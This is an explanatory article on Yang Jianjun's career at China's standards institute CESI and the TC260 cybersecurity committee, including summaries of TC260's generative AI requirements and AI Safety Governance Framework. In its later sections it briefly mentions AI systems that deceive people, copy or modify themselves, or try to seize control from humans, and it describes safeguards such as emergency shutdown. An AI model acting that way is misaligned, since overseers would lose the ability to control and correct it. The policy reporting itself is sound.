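# Yang Jianjun of the China Electronics Standardization Institute: career and work at TC260

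## Who Yang Jianjun is and what the institute and the committee do

Yang Jianjun (杨建军) is a Chinese standards official who served as secretary-general of TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Yang Jianjun was also party secretary and a deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), the state research institute that houses the committee's permanent office. Others hold these posts now. Yang Xudong, a different person, was secretary-general of TC260 by September 2025.

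Outside China, the committee is probably best known for the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document on AI risks that it first published in September 2024. Most of its work is on national standards, which cover matters such as cryptography, authentication and personal data. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 of them and had over 80 more in progress, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is a European project that follows Chinese standards.

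### People with the same name

Yang is among the most common Chinese surnames and Jianjun (建军, "build the army") is a common given name, so a search for the three characters also turns up other people. One is a legal scholar at Northwest University of Political Science and Law in Xi'an. Another is an optics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute in Changchun. According to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences staff page *杨建军*, this researcher completed a doctorate in Xi'an in 1999, did research in Germany, Sweden and the United States, held a chair at Nankai University from 2010 to 2016, and has worked in Changchun since January 2017. The publications listed there are overwhelmingly about the effects of very short laser pulses on metals and other materials.

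Readers are unlikely to mistake a paper on laser-etched tungsten for the work of a standards official. The legal scholar named Yang Jianjun is harder to rule out by subject, since a lawyer may well write about data protection or AI regulation, which TC260 also covers. In those cases readers have to go by the affiliation or, if a text gives none, by whether CESI or TC260 appears alongside the name. Hong (2023), *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展*, a set of slides on mainland data law by Hong Yanqing of Beijing Institute of Technology, clearly refers to the standards official, because one line gives the characters 杨建军, the title of TC260 secretary-general and CESI as employer.

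A 2026 roster lists a Yang Jianjun who may be the same official in a later post, but could as easily be someone else. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) gives 114 names for TC28, the separate committee for general information technology standards, including a Yang Jianjun of "The 5th Research Institute, MIIT". A match is plausible because MIIT, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, also oversees CESI, and TC28's secretary-general comes from CESI. But the roster gives the name only in Roman letters, which several different Chinese names share, and it doesn't connect this person with CESI or TC260.

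### The institute

CESI (中国电子技术标准化研究院) dates from 1963. *China Electronics Standardization institute(CESI)*, a profile on a platform of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, describes it as a public institution directly under MIIT. It began by developing individual standards and now also does testing, calibration, certification, training and industry research. CESI is separate from MIIT's own departments. Its staff do technical work for the government, but government bodies make the formal decisions.

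Much of that work is administering committees. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *China Electronics Standardization Institute*, an undated profile by an industry group, credits CESI with the secretariats of 11 national committees. CESI also manages 54 "mirrors", the domestic groups that prepare China's position for a given international committee. TC260 is one of several committees housed at CESI, and presumably one of the most politically important.

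The government also gives CESI administrative jobs. Under the *网络安全标识管理办法* (2026), CESI registers voluntary cybersecurity labels for internet-connected products and publishes information about them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued these rules with MIIT and the police ministry.

CESI's senior titles are easy to confuse in translation. The president (院长) heads the administration. Vice presidents (副院长), also called deputy directors or deputy heads in English, work under the president. The party secretary (党委书记) heads the institute's Communist Party committee. Such committees normally have a large say in senior appointments and major decisions at Chinese public institutions. President and party secretary are different posts, so calling the party secretary "the head" of CESI is ambiguous. One person can hold both a Party post and an administrative one,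 and Yang Jianjun held posts of both kinds.

### The committee

China's national standards authority, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), approved the creation of TC260 in April 2002. Hong says the committee covers information security technology, mechanisms, services, management and evaluation. Its international counterpart is SC27, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on the same subject. Hong also cites a 2016 document from the central cyberspace authorities that made TC260 the single channel for national cybersecurity standards. Ministries that want a national standard in this field must go through the committee, which organises all applications for new projects and all submissions for review and approval.

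For most of its existence, the committee was called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (全国信息安全标准化技术委员会). Its present name has "cybersecurity" in place of "information security". The name probably changed between May 2023, when Hong's slides still used the old one, and 19 February 2024, the date of a notice that used "Cybersecurity", as SESEC reported it. Documents under the earlier name concern the same committee, which has kept its number.

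The committee's chair comes from the internet regulator, the CAC. USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, reported in *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* that CAC vice minister Wang Xiujun became chair when the committee's second term began in January 2016. Hong's slides list Zhao Zeliang of the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party's name for the CAC, as chair. CAC deputy director Wang Jingtao was the chair at a plenary on 31 March 2026, according to the agenda SESEC (2026) published.

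The vice-chairs represent the other agencies with a stake in the field. Hong lists five:

- the CAC's own cybersecurity coordination bureau
- MIIT's cybersecurity administration
- the eleventh bureau of the Ministry of Public Security
- the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center
- the State Cryptography Administration

In 2016 there were seven such agencies, including the certification regulator and the state secrecy bureau. Several of them have overlapping regulatory responsibilities, and the committee is one of the places where they have to agree on a text.

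USITO counted 81 committee members in 2016, up from 48 in the first term, and four foreign companies had gained full membership for the first time. Hong gives 100 members and more than 650 member organisations. The members are the individuals who sit on the committee, while the organisations help draft standards through its working groups. Some of Hong's material may be older than the date on the slides, because they list a standard on the personal data that apps may collect as still awaiting approval, and that standard was published as GB/T 41391 in 2022. Hong's two totals are therefore best read as the committee's size in the early 2020s.

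Working groups draft the committee's standards. The groups that met in spring 2026 cover cryptography, authentication, security assessment, communications, security management, data security and emerging technologies. At the same gathering, the committee added Working Group 9 on AI security, led by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and a study group on international standards, led by Lin Ning of CESI. Working Group 9 started with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and Amazon.

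### What a secretary-general decides

A national technical committee has no legal personality, according to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for prospective members. A host institution therefore has to supply the office, staff and money. CESI hosts TC260, and Hong places the secretariat in CESI's cybersecurity research centre.

The governing rules are the Measures for the Administration of National Professional Standardisation Technical Committees, which SESEC's *Standardisation law* dates to 30 October 2020. Each committee also has working rules for its secretariat. One example is the Second Institute of Oceanography's *全国海洋标准化技术委员会海洋调查技术与方法分技术委员会秘书处工作细则*, which covers a small subcommittee on marine surveying. Under these rules, the secretariat is a permanent office that handles all daily business. The secretary-general is responsible for it, under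 the chair's leadership. The host institution nominates a technical expert for the post, and SAC must approve the appointment. The subcommittee's rules predate the 2020 measures and apply to a much lower-ranking body than TC260, so they indicate the type of office but don't establish TC260's own terms.

The Standardization Administration of China's *第一届全国机械储能标准化技术委员会（SAC/TC622）组成方案*, the plan for a committee on mechanical energy storage, shows the same pattern. The secretary-general works for the institute that hosts the secretariat and is also one of the 52 members. TC260's secretary-general in 2016 was Gao Lin, then a vice president of CESI. A secretary-general therefore answers to the host institute as an employee and to the chair on committee business. At TC260, the host is an MIIT institute and the chair is a CAC official.

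The office has influence over procedure. Under the Shenzhen guide, the secretariat assesses candidates for membership and draws up the list that goes to SAC. TC260's secretariat can also interpret the committee's drafting rules, under the last article of a text that SESEC (2019) published in English. The secretary-general cannot adopt a standard. Members vote on each standard's text, and they must also supervise the chair, the secretary-general and the committee's spending.

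The voting thresholds are meant to stop a narrow majority from passing a standard. A 2016 draft of the committee rules called for two-thirds in favour and less than a quarter against, according to ANSI's *SAC Announces Draft Methods for the Administration of National Technical Committees* (2016). No single interest group could hold more than half the seats.

### From proposal to national standard

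The procedure is set out in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), in force since March 2023 and available in English as SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022). For example, TC260's current project 20260951-T-469 is a method for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. The T marks a recommended standard, which will eventually have the prefix GB/T. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists the project as under drafting.

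Any agency, company, association or citizen may propose a recommended standard to the committee. The committee judges whether the standard is necessary and feasible, sends the proposal to the relevant ministry or industry association for review, and then submits an application form and a first draft to SAC. The secretariat prepares and sends these documents because it handles the committee's daily business.

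Before approving a project, SAC has a specialist body assess the application and invites public comment, generally for at least 30 days. If SAC agrees, it issues a project plan. The secretariat has no vote at this stage but handles communication with the working groups. In February 2024, for instance, it notified them that seventeen TC260 projects had been approved. A recommended standard generally has 18 months from the plan to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to six months. If the plan for the AI grading method dates from early 2026, the standard would be due in the second half of 2027.

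The secretariat is most closely involved with the text during drafting. Under TC260's rules, the lead organisation has 30 days to call for participants, who must belong to one of the working groups, and it reports the list and the division of labour to the secretariat. A representative of the secretariat attends the opening meeting. The drafters then meet at least every two months, and a participant that misses two meetings in a row drops out.

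The draft goes online for public comment with an explanatory note, generally for at least 60 days. Earlier practice was looser. The lawyers Stratford and Luo recorded seven TC260 drafts that were released on 21 December 2016 with a deadline of 2 February 2017, 43 days later. The committee must process the comments and later submit a written response to them. The lead organisation also has the participants try out the standard and reports the results to the secretariat.

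The committee examines the revised draft at a technical review meeting, and everyone present signs the minutes. A draft that fails goes back for changes and a second review. If the committee cannot agree, it can ask to end the project. The secretariat prepares the meeting, and the secretary-general may take part as a member with one vote.

The committee assembles the final text of the standard, the explanatory note, the summary of comments and the minutes, and the secretariat's part ends when this package is complete. The relevant ministry or association reviews the package before it goes to SAC, which has a specialist body check the procedure and the content. SAC then approves, numbers and announces the standard.

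Ministries have more control over compulsory standards, which carry the prefix GB. The responsible ministry applies for the project and organises the drafting, and a technical committee acts only as far as that ministry authorises it. The State Council, or a body it has authorised, approves the standard.

The secretariat has more freedom with documents that are not national standards. In March 2026 it released a draft practice guide on the security of consumer cameras for comment, and at that month's plenary it released five technical reports, one of them on AI agents. These documents carry no GB number and need no project plan from SAC, but they can still be important. The camera guide is the basis for testing under the new cybersecurity label, which CESI registers, and a proposal to turn the guide into a national standard went before a working group within weeks.

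## Posts at the institute and the committee, and who holds them now

The earliest firm date in Yang Jianjun's career is 24 September 2019, when the trade newspaper *China Electronics News* printed an article on industrial cybersecurity under Yang's name and gave Yang's title as vice president of CESI. Yang must have been appointed before then, but the date is unclear, as are Yang's education and earlier jobs.

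### Vice president of CESI by September 2019

Yang Jianjun's *筑盾工业互联网安全 护航高质量发展大计* (2019) is about the "industrial internet", the Chinese policy term for linking factory machines, control systems and business software over networks. It was the second article in a newspaper series explaining guidance that MIIT and nine other government bodies had recently issued on securing these networks. Much of it restates official policy, as one would expect from a vice president of a ministry institute, but the passages on what was going wrong are more informative.

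Yang Jianjun started from the view that factory control systems dated from a time when they had few outside connections. Their planners focused on function and stability and gave little thought to attacks. As more machines went online, attackers could reach these systems, and neither the old equipment nor the newer industrial platforms had adequate defences.

Responsibility for security was also unclear. Yang Jianjun wanted ministries to supervise, platform companies to be clear about their security duties, and factories to identify their critical equipment and data and assess the risks before connecting to a platform. Inside companies, Yang saw poor planning, poor coordination between departments, and security rules that lagged far behind.

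The last complaint was about standards, which are CESI's own business. China's general cybersecurity standards were fairly mature by 2019, but few dealt with industrial networks. Standards for secure access and data protection were still missing, and the government wanted at least 20 urgently needed standards. Yang Jianjun mentioned two national standards in preparation, one for industrial internet platforms and one for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery. Both titles begin with "Information security technology", as TC260 standards usually did in those years. Yang was therefore already writing about the committee's field, although the byline gives only the CESI post.

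In the bluntest passage, Yang Jianjun urged officials to learn from the "shortcomings and drawbacks" of running cybersecurity by administrative order and to give companies more room to act on their own initiative, with technical standards, implementation guides and worked examples to help them. Cutting red tape was government policy at the time, and Yang Jianjun invoked that policy by name, so the advice was less daring than it sounds. It also suits a standards institute, which has more to offer when regulators issue fewer direct orders.

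Yang Jianjun also argued that inspectors should find real problems and help companies fix them, and that companies should not install protections just for show. The article also describes a serious shortage of cybersecurity specialists, especially senior people with a mix of skills. To address it, Yang Jianjun proposed more university teaching, joint training with industry, exercises and competitions.

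It is unclear which cybersecurity standards, if any, Yang Jianjun helped to draft. Standards are harder to attribute to an individual than signed articles, because a Chinese national standard normally lists its drafting organisations and drafters separately, so readers cannot be sure which organisation a drafter works for. The name 杨建军 is common, so a drafter with that name could be someone else even when CESI is among the drafting organisations. It is also unclear whether Yang held posts in international committees or trade associations.

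### Secretary-general of TC260 by May 2023

The evidence for the committee post is the list of officers in Hong's slides of May 2023. The list is undated, but it cannot be older than March 2018, because it places the chair in the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a commission the Party created that month by upgrading an earlier "leading group".

Yang Jianjun's start date is just as uncertain. According to USITO, Gao Lin was secretary-general in 2016, so Yang Jianjun took over between then and May 2023. Someone else may have held the post in between.

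A Gao Lin also appears in Hong's list, as a vice-chair of the committee from the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau. This is probably the same person, since the name and field match. If so, the earlier secretary-general had moved from CESI to the internet regulator and stayed on the committee in a higher post.

Zhao Xinhua, not Yang Jianjun, was president of CESI in May 2021 and signed *加快建设高水平融合发展标准体系* (2021) with that title. The article, in the same newspaper, is about standards for bringing information technology into manufacturing.

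### Party secretary of CESI by August 2024

Yang Jianjun was party secretary and deputy director of CESI by 25 August 2024. *China's First AI Standardization Research Institute Established in Beijing E-Town* (Nimish, 2024) lists Yang under both titles among the guests at the opening of the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Standardization Research Institute. If "deputy director" is the same post as the vice presidency given in the 2019 byline, Yang had kept that post and also become party secretary.

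The source is weak for a career record. It appeared on an Indian electronics news site and reads like a press release from Beijing E-Town, the development zone in south-east Beijing where the new institute is based. Its titles are probably reliable, since Chinese organisers tend to be careful in listing officials. It is much less useful on what Yang Jianjun did there. Nimish quotes only the chairman of a local AI company and an unnamed E-Town official.

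The unveiling took place at a forum during the World Robot Conference. The other guests were Gao Niandong, the head of Beijing's market regulator; Su Jun of Tsinghua University; and Zhang Qiang, E-Town's Party chief. CESI's part in the project is unclear, because Nimish does not describe the institute as a founder or partner. Yang Jianjun may have been there only as a senior figure from the national standards institute.

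The new institute's programme covers standards for computing power, algorithms and data, and for industrial uses of AI. Robotics comes first, and the institute plans to extend the approach to fields such as autonomous driving. The programme also covers risks to society, such as those involving ethics and access. The institute offers companies a platform for testing AI products against standards and helps them join standards projects at home and abroad.

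Local industrial policy explains much of this. E-Town was trying to become Beijing's centre for AI. It had a public computing platform with 5,000 petaflops in use and planned to double that. It was also backing demonstration projects in ten areas, including self-driving cars and drug development, with total investment of more than 10 billion yuan. A standards institute nearby would help local companies shape the rules for their own products.

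### The change of secretary-general

Yang Xudong was secretary-general of TC260 by September 2025. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* lists him with that title as a keynote speaker at the plenary, alongside the chairs of two international committees, SC27 and SC44. The event, one of TC260's twice-yearly Standards Weeks, ran from 14 to 18 September.

Reports on the two previous Standards Weeks do not show when the secretary-general changed. SESEC (2024) covered the meeting in Haikou on 8–11 December 2024 and named several speakers, including the chair, Wang Jingtao, but no secretary-general. The same is true of SESEC's *TC260 Organized its First Standards Week of 2025 in Suzhou,Jiangsu Province*, which covers the meeting of 15–17 April 2025 and mentions the secretariat only as a co-host. Either Yang Jianjun or Yang Xudong could have held the office at each meeting.

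On this evidence, the handover took place between May 2023 and September 2025. It could have happened earlier if the list Hong presented was already out of date.

Yang Xudong was CESI's president by 15 July 2025 and, SESEC reported, presented the work report at a plenary of TC28. As TC260's host, CESI nominates the committee's secretary-general, so Yang Xudong probably joined the institute before taking over at the committee. The date of joining the institute is also unclear.

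All three known secretaries-general of TC260 were senior managers at CESI. Gao Lin was a vice president in 2016, Yang Jianjun was a vice president by 2019, and Yang Xudong was president. Fan Kefeng, also a vice president, held the equivalent post at TC28 in July 2025. The job seems to go to someone in CESI's senior leadership, which would explain why it changes hands when that leadership changes.

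### Who runs CESI and the secretariat now

CESI has had a good deal of turnover. The dates in this table show when a source used the title for the person, not when the person was appointed.

| Office | Known holders |
|---|---|
| President of CESI | Zhao Xinhua (May 2021), Yang Xudong (July 2025), Liu Xiangang (October 2026) |
| Party secretary of CESI | Yang Jianjun (August 2024), Zhu Xiumei (October 2026) |
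| Secretary-general of TC260 | Gao Lin (2016), Yang Jianjun (May 2023), Yang Xudong (September 2025) |
| Secretary-general of TC28 | Fan Kefeng (July 2025), Liu Xiangang (June 2026) |

Yang Xudong had moved to the ministry by June 2026. SESEC's TC28 roster for that month lists Yang Xudong as a vice-chair from MIIT's Department of Electronic Information. Xu Wenli, a deputy head of the department, had been a vice-chair the previous summer, so Yang Xudong may have taken over the department's seat. The roster also lists Liu Xiangang as secretary-general of TC28, which is a different post from secretary-general of TC260.

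Liu Xiangang was president of CESI by 13 October 2026, when Xinhua's *工业和信息化部将以标准引领新产业创新生态建设* (2026) covered a forum the institute organised on standards for new industries.

By 30 October, Yang Jianjun was no longer CESI's party secretary. MIIT's *中国电子技术标准化研究院工会第十届会员代表大会第一次会议召开* (2026), a notice about a congress of CESI's staff union, names Zhu Xiumei as party secretary and Zhang Gengsheng as deputy party secretary. Yang therefore left the post at some point in the 26 months after the Beijing opening.

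Yang Xudong is unlikely to still be secretary-general of TC260 after moving to MIIT, since the committee's secretariat was still at CESI in spring 2026. No source names a successor.

The agenda for the plenary of 31 March 2026, which SESEC published, does not show who is secretary-general now. It names a speaker for every item except the release of five technical reports, where it lists only "TC260 Secretariat". Guo Nan, a CESI vice president, also spoke at the plenary, on a compulsory standard for wiping data from electronic products, but the agenda gives no committee title for Guo Nan. Both Guo Nan and Liu Xiangang have the seniority of earlier secretaries-general, but that does not show that either has the job.

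### Yang Jianjun's present role

Yang Jianjun's present role is unknown. The 2026 documents that name other CESI leaders are weak evidence that Yang has left, because none lists the full leadership. SESEC's *MIIT Reviewed Electronic Information Standardization for 2025* mentions two vice presidents, Fan Kefeng and Guo Nan, but only as participants in a ministry symposium on 3 February 2026. The union notice names the president, the Party secretary and the deputy Party secretary, and adds that the other members of the leadership attended. Yang could in principle have been one of them, still serving as a deputy head without the Party post.

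There is no basis for assuming that Yang Jianjun has retired. A transfer is also possible, since Yang Xudong left CESI for a government department and Gao Lin seems to have done the same.

The best lead is a possible match in the June 2026 roster of TC28, which lists a "Yang Jianjun" of MIIT's Fifth Research Institute. The institute's party secretary in May 2021 was Ji Zhonghua, according to *China Electronics News*, and it would be worth checking who holds that post now. A staff notice from the Fifth Institute that gives the name as 杨建军 and mentions previous service at CESI would confirm the match.

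## The committee's AI safety standards and what Yang Jianjun has said about them

Web searches found no speech, interview or signed article by Yang Jianjun about AI risk, although Chinese news archives and the websites of CESI and TC260 may hold some. The only known text under Yang's name is the 2019 newspaper article on factory networks. It favors standards over administrative orders, which would fit TC260's later AI work, but almost anyone at a standards institute would take the same position.

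TC260's documents are evidence of what the committee could agree on, but they cannot establish Yang's own views. Dozens of organisations draft them with guidance from government bodies, and any one official may have disagreed with parts of them.

Other officials spoke for the committee on AI. SESEC reported that at the committee's meeting in Wuhan on 1–4 November 2023, the chair, Zhao Zeliang, called for more research and standards on how large language models work and how companies train them. Zhao also wanted faster work on assessing AI-generated code. Gao Lin, a vice-chair, presented China's new rules on generative AI. SESEC's report does not mention Yang Jianjun.

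### The generative AI requirements of February 2024

On 29 February 2024 TC260 released a technical document for companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China. It has two English titles because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". TC260 called it *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

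The document was not a national standard, but companies had strong reason to follow it. SESEC explained that China's 2023 rules on generative AI call for a security assessment and that the document sets the criteria for it. A company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and it submits the report when it files its service with the authorities. If it does its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report.

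The checks begin with training data. A company must assess each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then repeats the check on the data it has collected. It needs licences or contracts for other people's data, records for data it gathers itself, and a legal basis, usually consent, for personal information. It must also train and test the people who label the data. If it builds on another company's foundation model, the authorities must already have that model on file.

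Content passes or fails based on a list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", ranging from inciting subversion to spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and twelve are kinds of business misconduct or harm to other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

To test the training data as a whole, the company draws at least 4,000 items at random and has people read them. At least 96% must be free of all 31 risks, so a sample of 4,000 may contain up to 160 bad items. A sample this large is fairly reliable. If 5% of the data were bad, the sample would contain about 200 bad items on average and almost never pass, while at 3% it would contain about 120 and nearly always pass. But the minimum sample does not grow with the data, and a company with a billion items could pass this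 test with 30 million bad ones. A second test uses keywords and classifiers to check at least a tenth of the data. It requires 98% to pass, but it can miss bad items that the software doesn't recognise.

The tests of the model's answers are looser. The company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It does this three times, checking the answers once by hand, once with keywords and once with a classifier. The model must also refuse 95% of at least 300 questions that it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it should. The second set comes from a question bank that includes China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that avoided all those subjects would probably fail.

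TC260 also told companies to be careful with AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. None of these dangers is on the list of 31, and the assessment has no specific test for them.

Companies must also assess how secure their supplies of chips and software are. CSET's translators noticed that this requirement was missing from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, released in October 2023.

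CSET noted that the document later became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654. The market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration (SAC) issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. CSET has translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

### Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), released on 9 September 2024, gives guidance on all kinds of AI. It is much broader than the February requirements and has no pass marks. TC260 presented it as a way to carry out the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative.

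TC260 sorted AI risks into two classes, with 13 risks in each. "Inherent" risks come from the technology: models and algorithms, data, and the systems that AI runs on. They include outputs that nobody can explain, poisoned training data and back doors in development tools. TC260 also put foreign export restrictions in this class, as a threat to China's supply of chips and software.

The second class covers risks in the use of AI, which TC260 divided into four groups:

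- cyberspace risks, such as deepfakes and automated cyberattacks
- real-world risks, such as accidents, crime and help with making weapons
- cognitive risks, such as filter bubbles and propaganda
- ethical risks, such as discrimination and upheaval in employment

TC260 lists loss of control among the ethical risks. It said that AI might in the future acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans".

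A table pairs each risk with technical measures. For weapons, developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training and be able to trace how customers use a system. For unexplained outputs, they should make the model's reasoning easier to follow. The only measure for loss of control is that AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have effective emergency controls. This is thin, because a system that escaped human control could be running elsewhere.

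The wider policy proposals include registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. TC260 did not say what the level should be.

The last part gives advice to developers, service providers and users. Developers should test for bias, try out models in isolated environments, work on alignment and be able to return a product to an earlier version. Providers should be open about what a product can't do, monitor it in operation and report safety incidents to the authorities. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human control, record when staff overrule it and be ready to switch to manual methods. Ordinary users get simpler advice, such as reading the terms of service and not entering sensitive information needlessly.

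In January 2025 TC260 published a draft "AI Security Standards System" that linked standards to the risks in version 1.0 of the framework, according to SESEC, and took comments until 21 February.

### Yang Jianjun's part in the 2024 documents

It is unclear whether Yang Jianjun was still secretary-general when TC260 released either document, because both came out between May 2023 and September 2025, when the post probably changed hands.

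The list of officers that Hong Yanqing presented in May 2023 seems to have been current. Zhao Zeliang and Gao Lin still held the committee posts listed for them when the Wuhan meeting took place that November. Hong is also a named drafter of the February 2024 requirements and so was well placed to know who ran the secretariat. Yang Jianjun was therefore probably in office for the October 2023 draft, and quite possibly for the final text four months later.

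It is less clear whether Yang Jianjun was secretary-general in September 2024, when version 1.0 came out. The committee had a new chair, Wang Jingtao, by that December, and the secretary-general may have changed in the same reshuffle. The guest list from the Beijing opening, two weeks before the release, gives Yang's posts at CESI but no TC260 title. This is weak evidence, since the event had little to do with the committee.

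No known source credits Yang Jianjun with a personal role in either document. The February requirements name 35 drafting organisations and 60 main drafters, but Yang Jianjun is not among the 60. Version 1.0 names no individual authors.

CESI's part in the February document is clearer, because CESI is listed first among the drafting organisations. There is no direct evidence that Yang Jianjun, a senior manager there in those years, assigned staff, chaired meetings or settled disputes over the text. Yang may well have done so, as such work is normal for a secretary-general and would not necessarily lead to being listed as a drafter.

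### Version 2.0, under a different secretary-general

Version 2.0 of the framework came out on 15 September 2025, the day after the plenary at which SESEC listed Yang Xudong as secretary-general. Crediting Yang Jianjun with "the TC260 framework" without specifying the version therefore also credits him with a document released under a different secretary-general.

Yang Xudong has no obvious claim to credit for the framework either. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under CAC guidance, according to the CAC's announcement, which is translated in Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Research institutes, AI organisations and companies also took part.

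Version 2.0 adds a third class of risk, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also describes a new five-level risk scale, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Advice for each stage of a system's life replaced the separate advice for developers, providers and users. The text of version 1.0 has only two classes of risk, although Geopolitechs describes it as having three.

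Loss of control is more prominent than before. Sheehan and Singer (2025), who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, point to a new appendix on trustworthy AI in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The appendix's first principle is that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and its suggested safeguards include "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer also found much more on misuse of open models and on weapons knowledge. They were unimpressed by the remedy for open models, which was little more than a call for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

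In a Chinese commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong Yanqing counted the attention to extreme risks among the most important updates and wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. This slightly overstates what was new, because version 1.0 already covered both weapons and AI seizing control. The larger change is in the detail and the countermeasures.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. TC260 published an English text, but the release was at a domestic cybersecurity event, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. They expect control of political content to remain the government's first concern in AI regulation, and they think China still gives more weight to development than to risk. On this reading, the framework is a serious guide to future standards but a much weaker guide to how the government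 will rank the risks.

### The AI security projects of 2026

Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft one of those standards, for grading AI risks. By spring 2026, the agenda of Working Group 9, the AI security group, included a draft for comment.

SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports eight new proposals and five standards in development at the group's first meeting, though the agenda lists only six of the proposals. They cover large models in government, AI that writes code, safe training data and the detection of AI-generated content. Another draft covers AI and minors. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), the group met again in Shanghai on 12–13 May, where more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards.

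Two of the projects are for mandatory standards, unlike the framework, which is voluntary. One covers AI services that imitate human personalities and relationships. The CAC issued rules for these services in April 2026, and the drafters now have to revise the standard to match. They have been arguing over how to prevent users from becoming too dependent and protect children, and how users should be able to delete a chatbot's memories. The group's leaders expect approval in April 2027.

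The other mandatory standard is for AI agents, programs that can use other software to carry out tasks. The CAC proposed it and China Mobile is leading the drafting. Developers would have to control which tools and system permissions an agent can use, keep logs, let humans intervene in high-risk operations, and provide a way to shut the agent down in an emergency. A separate proposal from the data security group would require two human checks, where necessary, for some high-impact uses.

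These are more concrete versions of an idea that runs through the committee's guidance. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), which explains the committee's ethics guidelines, lists "Control remains with humans" as one of nine principles. The agent standard would turn part of that principle into a legal requirement. Some participants think this is premature because the definition of an agent is still unclear and the technology is immature, and they worry that binding rules could hold back innovation.
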